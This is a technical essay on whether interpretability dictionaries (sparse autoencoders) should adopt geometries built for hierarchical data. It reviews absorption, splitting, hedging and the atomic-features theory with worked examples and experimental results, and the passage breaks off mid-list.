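# Should Interpretability Dictionaries Use Geometries Designed for Hierarchical Data?

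## Dictionaries, concept trees and what geometry means here

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. One of its main tools for language models is the dictionary, a long list of vectors learned from data. A researcher can rebuild the model's internal state by combining a few of these vectors at a time. Ideally, each vector stands for one concept that a person could name. The dictionaries in common use don't record how their vectors relate to one another, but many concepts belong to hierarchies. For example, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Some geometries suit such hierarchies, and the best known is hyperbolic space, a curved space with far more room than ordinary flat space. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability dictionaries should use these geometries, and the dispute is confusing partly because people use the word "geometry"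 for several different things.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, an activation has 512 numbers; large models use thousands. The individual numbers are rarely informative. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space instead of its own neuron. These directions overlap a little, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at any one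 token.

Researchers call the idea that concepts correspond to directions the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) it takes a compact form. Give each concept its own vector c, and the activation h is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", where one might expect the activation to be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". It is surprising that concepts would simply add up in a network full of nonlinear steps. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an image model. The activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activation for a picture of both. The same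 was true for photographs of a dog and a cat. Adding activations also beat a baseline on ten further examples, while adding raw pixels did not. Ten examples from one vision model are thin support for a general law, but they show what the hypothesis predicts.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that they did not all mean the same thing by it. In the strong version, every feature a model uses is a linear direction. That is false of some language models, which place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are directions, which is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, and to specify whether a concept can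 merely be read off the activation or whether the model also uses it.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual way to look for them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large store of activations. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a list of numbers f(x), one for each unit, or latent:

f(x) = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

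Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b and b_enc are learned constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. A latent with a value above zero is active, or "fires". The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W f(x) + b

The matrix W is the dictionary, and each of its columns is the vector for one latent. The decoder computes x̂ by multiplying each active latent's vector by how strongly the latent fires, summing the results, and adding b. A decoder of this kind can only scale and add vectors, however elaborate the encoder is, and much of the dispute about geometry concerns the decoder equation.

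Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ under a rule that keeps most latents at zero. Cunningham and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a penalty on the sum also shrinks the values of latents that should fire, which hurts the reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent fires only above a threshold, need a lot of tuning to reach a chosen sparsity.

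The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. A TopK rule sets it directly, and a penalty changes it indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give good reason to think that L0 affects whether an SAE finds the right directions, though most researchers have treated it as a free choice between fewer latents and better reconstruction. They trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 50 known directions, with 11 present on average. The SAE found the true directions when L0 was 11, but blended directions that tend to occur together when L0 was 5. The blended dictionary still had lower error (2.73) than an SAE set to the true directions and held to the same L0 (4.88), so low error does not prove that a dictionary is correct. This matters particularly for hierarchies, because a concept such as "owl" reliably occurs with its parent concept, "bird".

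Latents come without names, so a researcher or a language model reads the passages on which a latent fires and guesses what they share. In the automated version, which Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model describes the latent and then predicts from that description where the latent will fire in other text. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

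One latent they describe fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's predicted probability that an "s" comes next. Two others fire on apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". The three are clearly related, but the dictionary is "flat", meaning that it lists them as separate entries without recording how they are related.

### Concept trees and WordNet

In a concept tree, every concept except the topmost has exactly one parent, a more general concept that it implies. For example, animal is at the top and has two children, bird and mammal; owl is a child of bird, and dog is a child of mammal. If latents followed this tree, the owl latent would never fire without the bird and animal latents. Real SAEs sometimes break this rule through absorption, in which a parent latent does not fire because a child latent also represents the parent concept.

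Strict trees are a simplification because they give each concept only one parent. A dog is both a mammal and a pet, and neither category implies the other. The more general structure is a directed acyclic graph, which allows a concept to have several parents. Its arrows run from parent to child, and following them never leads back to the starting concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) define a concept hierarchy this way. They leave out redundant arrows, such as one from animal to owl when a path through bird already exists. They also allow looser relations than "is a kind of", so "tennis racket" counts as a child of "tennis" although a racket is not a kind of sport. A hierarchy of kinds and a hierarchy of topics can look quite different, so results about one may not carry over to the other.

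Researchers who want a hierarchy to compare against usually use WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in the 1980s. As Miller (1995) explains in *WordNet*, the database groups words with the same meaning into sets and connects the sets with several types of link. The relevant type here connects a concept to its hypernym, the more general concept it is a kind of, as in sugar maple to maple, maple to tree, and tree to plant. Parts have a separate type of link, so a brim is recorded as part of a hat, not as a kind of hat. Miller notes that a concept usually has only one hypernym, which is why the nouns form a hierarchy.

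Dog is an exception, with two parents in WordNet. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a documentation page for a Python language-processing library, lists them as "canine" and "domestic animal". "Entity" is at the top of WordNet's graph, above dog and everything else in the example. The five-concept tree above omits one of dog's parents and several levels between dog and mammal.

### Distance, distortion and curvature

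A metric assigns a distance to every pair of points, such that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. A tree has a natural metric, the number of steps on the shortest path between two points. Owl is one step from bird, two from animal and four from dog.

To embed a tree is to give each concept a point in some space. Distortion measures how far the distances in the space depart from those in the tree. Chawla, Filtser and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz extensions and outlier embeddings into trees*, define it as the largest multiplicative change in any pairwise distance. van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, give a recipe for computing it. For every pair of concepts, divide the distance in the space by the distance in the tree, then divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest:

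distortion = (largest ratio) / (smallest ratio)

A value of 1 is perfect, because it means every distance has stretched by the same factor. The value has no upper limit, and a single badly placed pair is enough to raise it. Some researchers instead report the average relative error, which can stay low even when a small part of the tree is badly wrong, so it helps to check which measure a paper uses.

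The five concepts form a chain (owl, bird, animal, mammal, dog), and a chain fits on a straight line with distortion 1. If we add robin as a second child of bird, then owl, robin and animal are each one step from bird and two steps from one another. To reproduce those distances in flat space, bird would have to lie halfway between each pair of the other three, which is impossible. The best arrangement of these four puts bird at the centre of an equilateral triangle, with a distortion of 2/√3, or about 1.15, and extra dimensions do not reduce it. A single branching therefore rules out a perfect flat embedding, though an error of 15% is small.

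Curvature describes how fast space grows with distance from a point. On a flat plane, a circle's circumference grows in proportion to its radius. On a sphere, which has positive curvature, it grows more slowly. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, it grows exponentially. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 on a flat plane and about 69,000 on the standard hyperbolic plane. The number of concepts in a branching tree also multiplies from level to level, which is why van Spengler and Mettes call hyperbolic space a natural home for trees.

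Some geometries represent hierarchy mainly through order or containment rather than distance. An order embedding represents "is a kind of" as an inequality between coordinates. An entailment cone is a region attached to a concept's point that must contain its more specific concepts, and a box embedding puts the owl box inside the bird box. These methods can represent every implication in a tree correctly without showing how many steps apart two concepts are. Conversely, an embedding with very accurate distances may not show which of two neighbouring concepts is the parent.

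### Four places where a geometry can enter

The rule that reconstructs the activation can use a particular geometry. A standard SAE uses the sum x̂ = Wf(x) + b, so the owl vector and the bird vector add. A designer could replace the sum with an operation in curved space. A designer who does this to explain the model, and not just to compress its activations, is making a claim about how the model builds those activations.

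A different kind of change is to constrain which latents may fire together. Training might prevent the owl latent from firing unless the bird latent fires, or might nest a small dictionary of broad concepts inside a larger one with finer concepts. Grandien and colleagues review several such designs, including one in which a high-level SAE has expert SAEs beneath it. None of these designs requires a curved space, and the decoder can still add vectors.

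Geometry can also be used after training, to map the finished latents. A researcher takes a flat SAE and arranges its latents by the angles between their vectors, or by how often one fires when another does. The map might be a graph or a set of points in a hyperbolic disc, and making it does not change the SAE's weights.

Last, geometry can enter through the evaluation metric, and the choice of metric can favour one kind of dictionary before any is trained. To test whether a child implies its parent, Grandien and colleagues take the inputs on which the child latent is active and compute the share on which the parent is active too, which requires no geometry. To test whether siblings resemble one another, they average the inputs on which each sibling fires most strongly and compare the averages by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors in flat space. Another evaluator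 might compare distances between latents with path lengths in WordNet.

Much of the disagreement about geometry comes from mixing up these places. If a hyperbolic map of an SAE's latents has distortion close to 1, that is evidence that the relations on the map are tree-like, but it is not by itself a reason to replace the linear decoder. Finding that a model's later layers read concepts off the activation linearly would support a linear decoder, and researchers could still draw the map in whatever space makes it easiest to read.

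### Three positions

Defenders of the flat dictionary would leave the list as it is. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) develops a theory in which every activation is a sparse sum of features from one fixed set, which includes both general and specific features. On this theory, a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity recovers both bird and owl without a built-in tree.

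Others still reconstruct activations as a sum of features, but build the tree into the dictionary by arranging features in levels or giving them explicit parents and children. They expect a flat SAE to keep getting parent concepts wrong until its training or architecture accounts for the hierarchy.

The third camp would change the geometry by placing concepts in hyperbolic space or in a system of orders, cones or boxes. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier work of this kind grew out of the view that standard flat representations are poorly suited to hierarchical relations.

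## How a flat dictionary can misdescribe a hierarchy

Researchers who want to build a tree into the dictionary and those who want to change its geometry agree that flat SAEs misrepresent hierarchical concepts in predictable ways. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reviews experiments on artificial data and finds that flat SAEs generally learn the right directions in favourable conditions, but fail in specific ways once the concepts form a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives two of these failures, absorption and splitting, as reasons for learning the hierarchy directly. Dictionaries with too few latents also show hedging, in which one latent blends several related concepts. There is good evidence for all of these failures, but it is less clear that they have anything to do with the curvature of the space.

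### Why absorption happens

Suppose a model represents "bird" with a vector p and "owl" with a vector c, both of length 1 and at right angles. On a token about a bird of no particular kind, the activation is p. On a token about an owl, it is p + c, since an owl is also a bird.

An SAE with two latents could learn p and c themselves. It could also learn p and the combined vector (p + c)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1. In that case the combined latent fires alone on an owl token, with a value of √2, and the bird latent stays silent. If a quarter of all bird tokens are about owls, the two dictionaries compare like this:

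| | Separate vectors: p and c | Absorbed vectors: p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on an owl token (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of latent values on an owl token (L1) | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 over all bird tokens | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but the absorbed dictionary is sparser. However, its bird latent misses a quarter of the birds. This is easy to overlook because the latent's decoder vector is still exactly p. Only its encoder vector has changed, to p − c, which gives 1 on a plain bird token and 0 on an owl token. Reading the passages on which the latent fires doesn't help much either. They are all about birds, since absorption removes correct firings without adding wrong ones.

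Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved a more general version. They let the parent's encoder vector be p − δc and the child's decoder vector be c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the L1 penalty on a child token is 2 − δ. Any increase in δ therefore lowers the training loss, so gradient descent can move from no absorption to full absorption without the loss ever rising. The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction. With vectors of length 1, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ increases, but only from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1.

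Training can also split a category unevenly between latents. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary in which one latent responds only to border collies and another responds to the other three dog breeds in the data. Its theorem links such patterns to partial minima of the training loss, which are roughly points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder would not lower the loss. This would explain why absorption persists despite careful training.

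Chanin and colleagues found the predicted pattern in artificial data. They made activations from four features at right angles to one another and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they made feature 1 fire only alongside feature 0, latent 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and latent 1's decoder vector became a mixture of both features. The other two features were unaffected.

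Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. In another run, feature 1 occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both features were present, which the researchers call partial absorption. Similarly, when the parent feature's strength varied from token to token, the parent latent fired weakly as a correction, and did not fire when the parent feature was weak.

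A TopK SAE has no penalty on latent values, but absorption can still help it by freeing one of its k places. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with 12 features and an average budget of two active latents. The features' firing probabilities imply that 2.14 were present on average, which is over the budget. Absorbing the parent into the child lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.9, which is within it. By the same arithmetic, a budget of three would remove most of the incentive, because the dictionary could then reach zero error with or without absorption. So this experiment shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but not that it occurs at every level of sparsity.

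### The first-letter experiment

Measuring absorption in a real language model requires a concept whose correct label is known for every token, so Chanin and colleagues chose spelling. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" is a child of a latent for "starts with S". They gave Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending in a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that final word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples, so if it succeeds, the letter can be read from a single direction.

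For each letter, the researchers then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The researchers scored latents and probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of correct tokens that cause a firing). None of the SAEs scored as high as the probes. In sparser SAEs, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, which is what absorption would produce.

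One SAE at layer 3 had a clear "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word and the S probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as that latent usually did. It therefore added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

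The researchers then checked whether the model used this hidden S component. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect smaller than 0.5. After they removed the S direction from the "short" latent's vector, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model relied on the "short" latent to identify the first letter of this token.

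To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues took the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the SAE's latents for that letter activated. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

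They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, and changing the width or sparsity reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the parent latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt.

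A two-level spelling hierarchy is quite unlike a tree of animals, and the experiment can't establish how often "bird" latents miss owls. But Grandien and colleagues found that absorption also damages concept hierarchies in SAEs trained on visual data, including SAEs whose designs impose some hierarchy. This could be a problem for latents that people might use as detectors. For example, a latent for deceptive behaviour could look reliable while missing the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

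### Splitting and hedging

Splitting happens when a wide SAE has several specific latents in place of one general latent in a narrower SAE. For example, the narrower SAE might have a latent for mathematics where the wide one has latents for algebra and geometry. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained probes on a growing number of latents. In a typical case, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01.

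*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the difference between splitting and absorption by treating each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In a split, the sets for the specific latents barely overlap and together make up the old general latent's set. In absorption, the parent latent's set is missing some inputs that belong to the child concept.

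A clean split is therefore often harmless. A researcher who wants "starts with L" can combine the uppercase and lowercase latents, and one who cares about capital letters may prefer them separate. Losing the general latent is a problem for a concept tree, though, because algebra and geometry would then be siblings without a parent. Splitting doesn't always cause this, and defenders of the flat dictionary have evidence that large SAEs often keep the general latents.

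Hedging is the opposite problem, and it occurs when the dictionary is too narrow. Suppose the SAE for birds and owls has only one latent, with the same vector for encoding and decoding. If that vector is p, the SAE reconstructs plain birds perfectly but loses c on every owl token, and the average squared error per bird token is 0.25. The best single vector contains about 0.3 of c for every 1 of p, so it represents neither "bird" nor "owl". It reconstructs plain birds slightly worse and owls much better, which lowers the average error to about 0.17.

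Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, calculated the loss for these same proportions and found that a mixture of parent and child minimizes it, with or without a sparsity penalty. The penalty makes no difference because the child never appears without the parent, so adding the child to the mixture causes no extra firings. They also trained one-latent SAEs. When the two features fired independently, the latent matched one of them. When the features were hierarchical, the latent became a blend, and when they tended not to fire together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature.

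The researchers tested for hedging in real SAEs by adding new latents. They expected that when a new latent learned a concept, older latents that had mixed in that concept should lose it. They added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAEs on the same text. They then measured how far the old decoder vectors had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift expected along random vectors. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

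In one case, a single added latent came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent whose direction changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. This looks like a child concept separating from its parent, though it is only one example.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no choice of width avoids both problems. The same SAE can also have both. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso think practically every SAE for a language model has fewer latents than the model has features, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss some features.

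### Regions of the wrong shape

Absorption and hedging come from the training objective, but the form of the encoder can also cause failures. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) studies the region of activation space in which each latent fires. If this region doesn't match the region that a concept occupies, the latent will miss some instances of the concept or fire on other things.

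The simplest SAEs use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. A latent with encoder vector w and constant b then fires on any activation x where w·x + b > 0. These activations form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU latents also fire on half-spaces, but with the boundary shifted. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if it is among the k strongest, which depends mostly on the activation's direction, so its region consists of wedges. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs therefore work best on concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, and TopK SAEs on concepts that differ in angle. A TopK SAE also uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated concepts.

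Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial concepts, each a cluster of points. In one experiment they placed six clusters around the centre of a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so any straight line that cuts off an inner cluster also cuts off at least one outer cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster, but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both.

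Another experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other types of SAE used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these restrictions. Each of its latents has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and converts the distances into non-negative values that sum to 1, most of them zero. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, which is not surprising because the researchers built it to handle the two properties they had put into the data.

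The tests on trained networks are more informative. On a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU did less well. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the best latents for all ten image classes, and its latents were perfect for four of them, including French horns and gas pumps. In a companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the same researchers argue that the usual plots of reconstruction error against sparsity can't show which concepts an SAE can find.

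These experiments don't test a hierarchy directly, because they use mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a parent and its child overlap by definition. Hindupur and colleagues mention hierarchical categories as one kind of concept that a flat boundary might fail to separate, but they don't compare parent latents with child latents. Their work does support the more general point that the geometry built into an SAE affects what it finds. But SpaDE uses ordinary Euclidean distance, and its decoder still adds up vectors.

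### Whether flat space is at fault

These failures don't show that flat space is unsuitable for representing a tree. In the absorption example, bird and owl had ordinary vectors in flat space, the activation was exactly their sum, and the correct dictionary reconstructed it without error. That dictionary scored worse only because it used more latents. Similarly, hedging results from minimising squared error with too few latents.

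*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests the same point at a larger scale, using artificial 768-dimensional activations generated from 16,384 features. Every feature was a linear direction by construction, and 10,880 of them belonged to 128 trees, in which a child could fire only if its parent did. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. This gap resembles the one researchers find in real language models, which suggests that flat SAEs don't fail only because real activations are curved.

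The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, which had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, while the probes had labels to learn from. The data also contained overlapping directions and other correlations, so hierarchy isn't the only possible cause of the errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE architectures and training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. I think this is half right. SAEs would struggle even if the hypothesis were true, but an experiment that assumes linear features can't show that real models have them.

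Sparsity alone can also make a dictionary lose the children instead of the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although here a shared parent latent replaces its children. They consider an activation that contains k children of one parent, such as apple, banana and pear. Each child's vector is the parent's vector plus a distinctive part of length α, and every active latent costs λ. Firing one latent per child costs λk and leaves no error. Firing only the parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone becomes cheaper when λ exceeds

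λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two children and about 1.33 for four. In all 30 simulated settings, the observed switch was within 5.3% of the predicted one. Zhang and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on such data, and 12 of 16 switched near the predicted threshold. The formula depends on the penalty per latent, the number of children and a length in flat space, but not on curvature.

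A curved decoder wouldn't automatically remove these incentives. If one latent can reconstruct an owl token and training still penalises active latents, then also activating the bird latent adds to the penalty unnecessarily. A supporter of hyperbolic space could reasonably reply that an owl's position in that space already identifies its ancestors, so no information is lost when the bird latent is inactive. However, absorbed vectors in flat space also keep a trace of the parent. In the example, the absorbed owl vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the bird vector, whereas a pure owl vector has a similarity of 0. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use absorption to recover the hierarchy. This would be harder in practice than in the example, since the similarity between the "short" latent and the S probe was only 0.12.

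## The case for keeping the flat dictionary

Defenders of the flat dictionary can accept these failures and argue that absorption and hedging happen when an SAE has too few latents, or too tight a limit on how many may fire, and that a bigger SAE with a looser limit would fix both. Anyone who wants a tree can work it out afterwards from which latents fire together. Peng and colleagues have developed this argument furthest.

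### Atoms and the recovery principle

Their theory is a stricter form of the linear representation hypothesis in which each feature also has a strength. If f(x) is the vector a language model produces for text x, then

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a direction of length 1, and each z is a non-negative number measuring how strongly the corresponding feature is present. The total number of features, M, may be very large, but no text has more than K of them. In addition, no combination of up to 2K directions may come close to cancelling out, so that the features can be recovered from the vector.

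Peng and colleagues call these features atoms because, if texts combine them in enough different ways, no other dictionary reproduces the vectors as efficiently. Any dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly needs at least K features for some texts, and one with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary, where separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better than a combined word. A person whose window overlooks a tree by a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

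Real SAEs have too few latents to hold every atom, so it matters what an undersized one learns. According to the recovery principle, an SAE with m latents and the right sparsity recovers every atom i for which

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here p_i is the share of texts that contain atom i, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers a longer run of atoms, starting with the most common.

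The proof starts from a dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms. Its average error is at most K · T(m), so a well-trained SAE of the same size must also have a small error. The SAE must therefore be accurate on any common combination of K atoms, at nearly all the strengths those atoms can take. Peng and colleagues show that this is possible only if some set of K latents spans almost the same subspace as the K atoms. If several common combinations have only "bird" in common, their subspaces meet in a single line, the direction for "bird". The matching sets of latents must then share exactly one latent, and it must point along that line.

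The proofs have been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so any doubts are about the assumptions. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed run of atoms grows only with the square root of m, so quadrupling the latents only doubles it. SAEs did much better in simulations. But the theorem requires the SAE to use exactly K latents per text, and nobody knows K for a real model.

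### What the theory predicts for parents and children

The recovery principle assumes that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. Hierarchies break this assumption, since "owl" never occurs without "bird". Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. They show that if a family is common enough, the SAE has one latent that fires on nearly the same texts where the parent occurs, and one such latent for each child.

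This theorem guarantees when the latents fire, but not their directions. For a parent p and child c with strengths z_p and z_c,

z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c) p + z_c (c − λp)

When λ is positive, the right-hand side is an equally sparse description in which both latents fire on the same texts as before. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ. With λ = −1 and both strengths equal to 1, the parent's coefficient is zero and the child's vector is c + p. Peng and colleagues rule out absorption by letting a child be stronger than its parent. The parent's coefficient would then have to be negative, and an SAE can't produce negative coefficients. In the earlier owl example the two strengths were always equal, so absorption never required a negative coefficient. The theorem identifies a condition under which absorption is no longer advantageous, but whether real features meet that condition is still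 an empirical question.

The theory could also explain why parents seem to disappear in larger SAEs. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent for this family learns a blend of all three, which fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and no latent fires on both animals. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves, including the parent. Peng and colleagues call the middle stage mesoscale feature splitting. I think their example explains the parent's disappearance better than its return. The two-latent dictionary already reconstructs both animals' vectors perfectly with one active latent each, so a third latent can't reduce the error unless the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately.

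### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors for about 90 million texts. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and k rose from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

If larger SAEs recover a longer run of the same atoms, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of directions (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, the figures fell to 48.5% and 38.9%. Two Gemini SAEs of that size that differed only in their random seed shared 54.5% of their directions. These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts stability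 only for common atoms. In the wider SAEs, latents that fired more often were much more likely to persist.

SAEs trained on different data should also share latents. Between pairs of 16,384-latent SAEs trained on five different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Some of the collections overlapped, which makes matches more likely. But principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gave a median match of 1% and a maximum of 15% on the same collections.

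The third prediction matters most here: a large enough SAE should recover parents and children together. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels:

- 26 first letters of English words, with 216 two-letter beginnings
- six continents, with 87 countries
- 499 biological groups, from kingdom down to genus

For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on one part of the data, then measured F1 on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This contradicts the idea that widening an SAE only replaces general latents with specific ones.

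They also found parents that disappeared and came back. The table gives the share of held-out words on which the Gemini SAE's best latent for "starts with a" fired:

| Latents in the SAE | k | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

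In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words. The largest SAE had a latent for "a" and one for each of the four two-letter beginnings, and these four each fired on 75% to 87% of their words. However, both k and width change between the rows. When the researchers set k to 128 throughout, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. That supports the case for the flat dictionary, because k is easy to raise, but it also means that the dip and return don't show the effect of width alone.

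A good F1 score also doesn't show that a parent latent fires on every child. If a parent category has 10,000 texts and 500 of them belong to one child, a latent that misses that child completely but makes no other mistakes still has an F1 of 0.97. When Peng and colleagues counted parent–child pairs, they required an F1 above only 0.6 for each latent, which a latent can reach while missing 57% of its category. The geography test is even weaker evidence about co-firing, because the researchers measured parent and child on different texts. They asked "what country is [city] in" to test for countries and "what continent is [city] in" to test for continents. Without such questions, no SAE could reliably detect the continent.

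An earlier workshop version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, made the looser claim that larger SAEs recover a larger set of stable features, which the researchers expected to be the atoms. Its fourth prediction was that different embedding models share features. The October paper reports this as a further result. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs share about 11,000 latents, or 8%, if a match requires a correlation of 0.7 between their firing patterns.

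### Reading a tree off finished latents

If general and specific latents are both present, a researcher can recover the hierarchy by counting. When the bird latent fires on nearly every text where the owl latent fires, but the owl latent fires on few of the bird texts, bird is probably the parent. Peng and colleagues draw an arrow from P to C if the latents pass these tests:

- C fires at least 100 times, P and C fire together at least 100 times, and P fires more often than C.
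- P is active on at least 70% of C's texts. To allow for small samples, the 70% applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.
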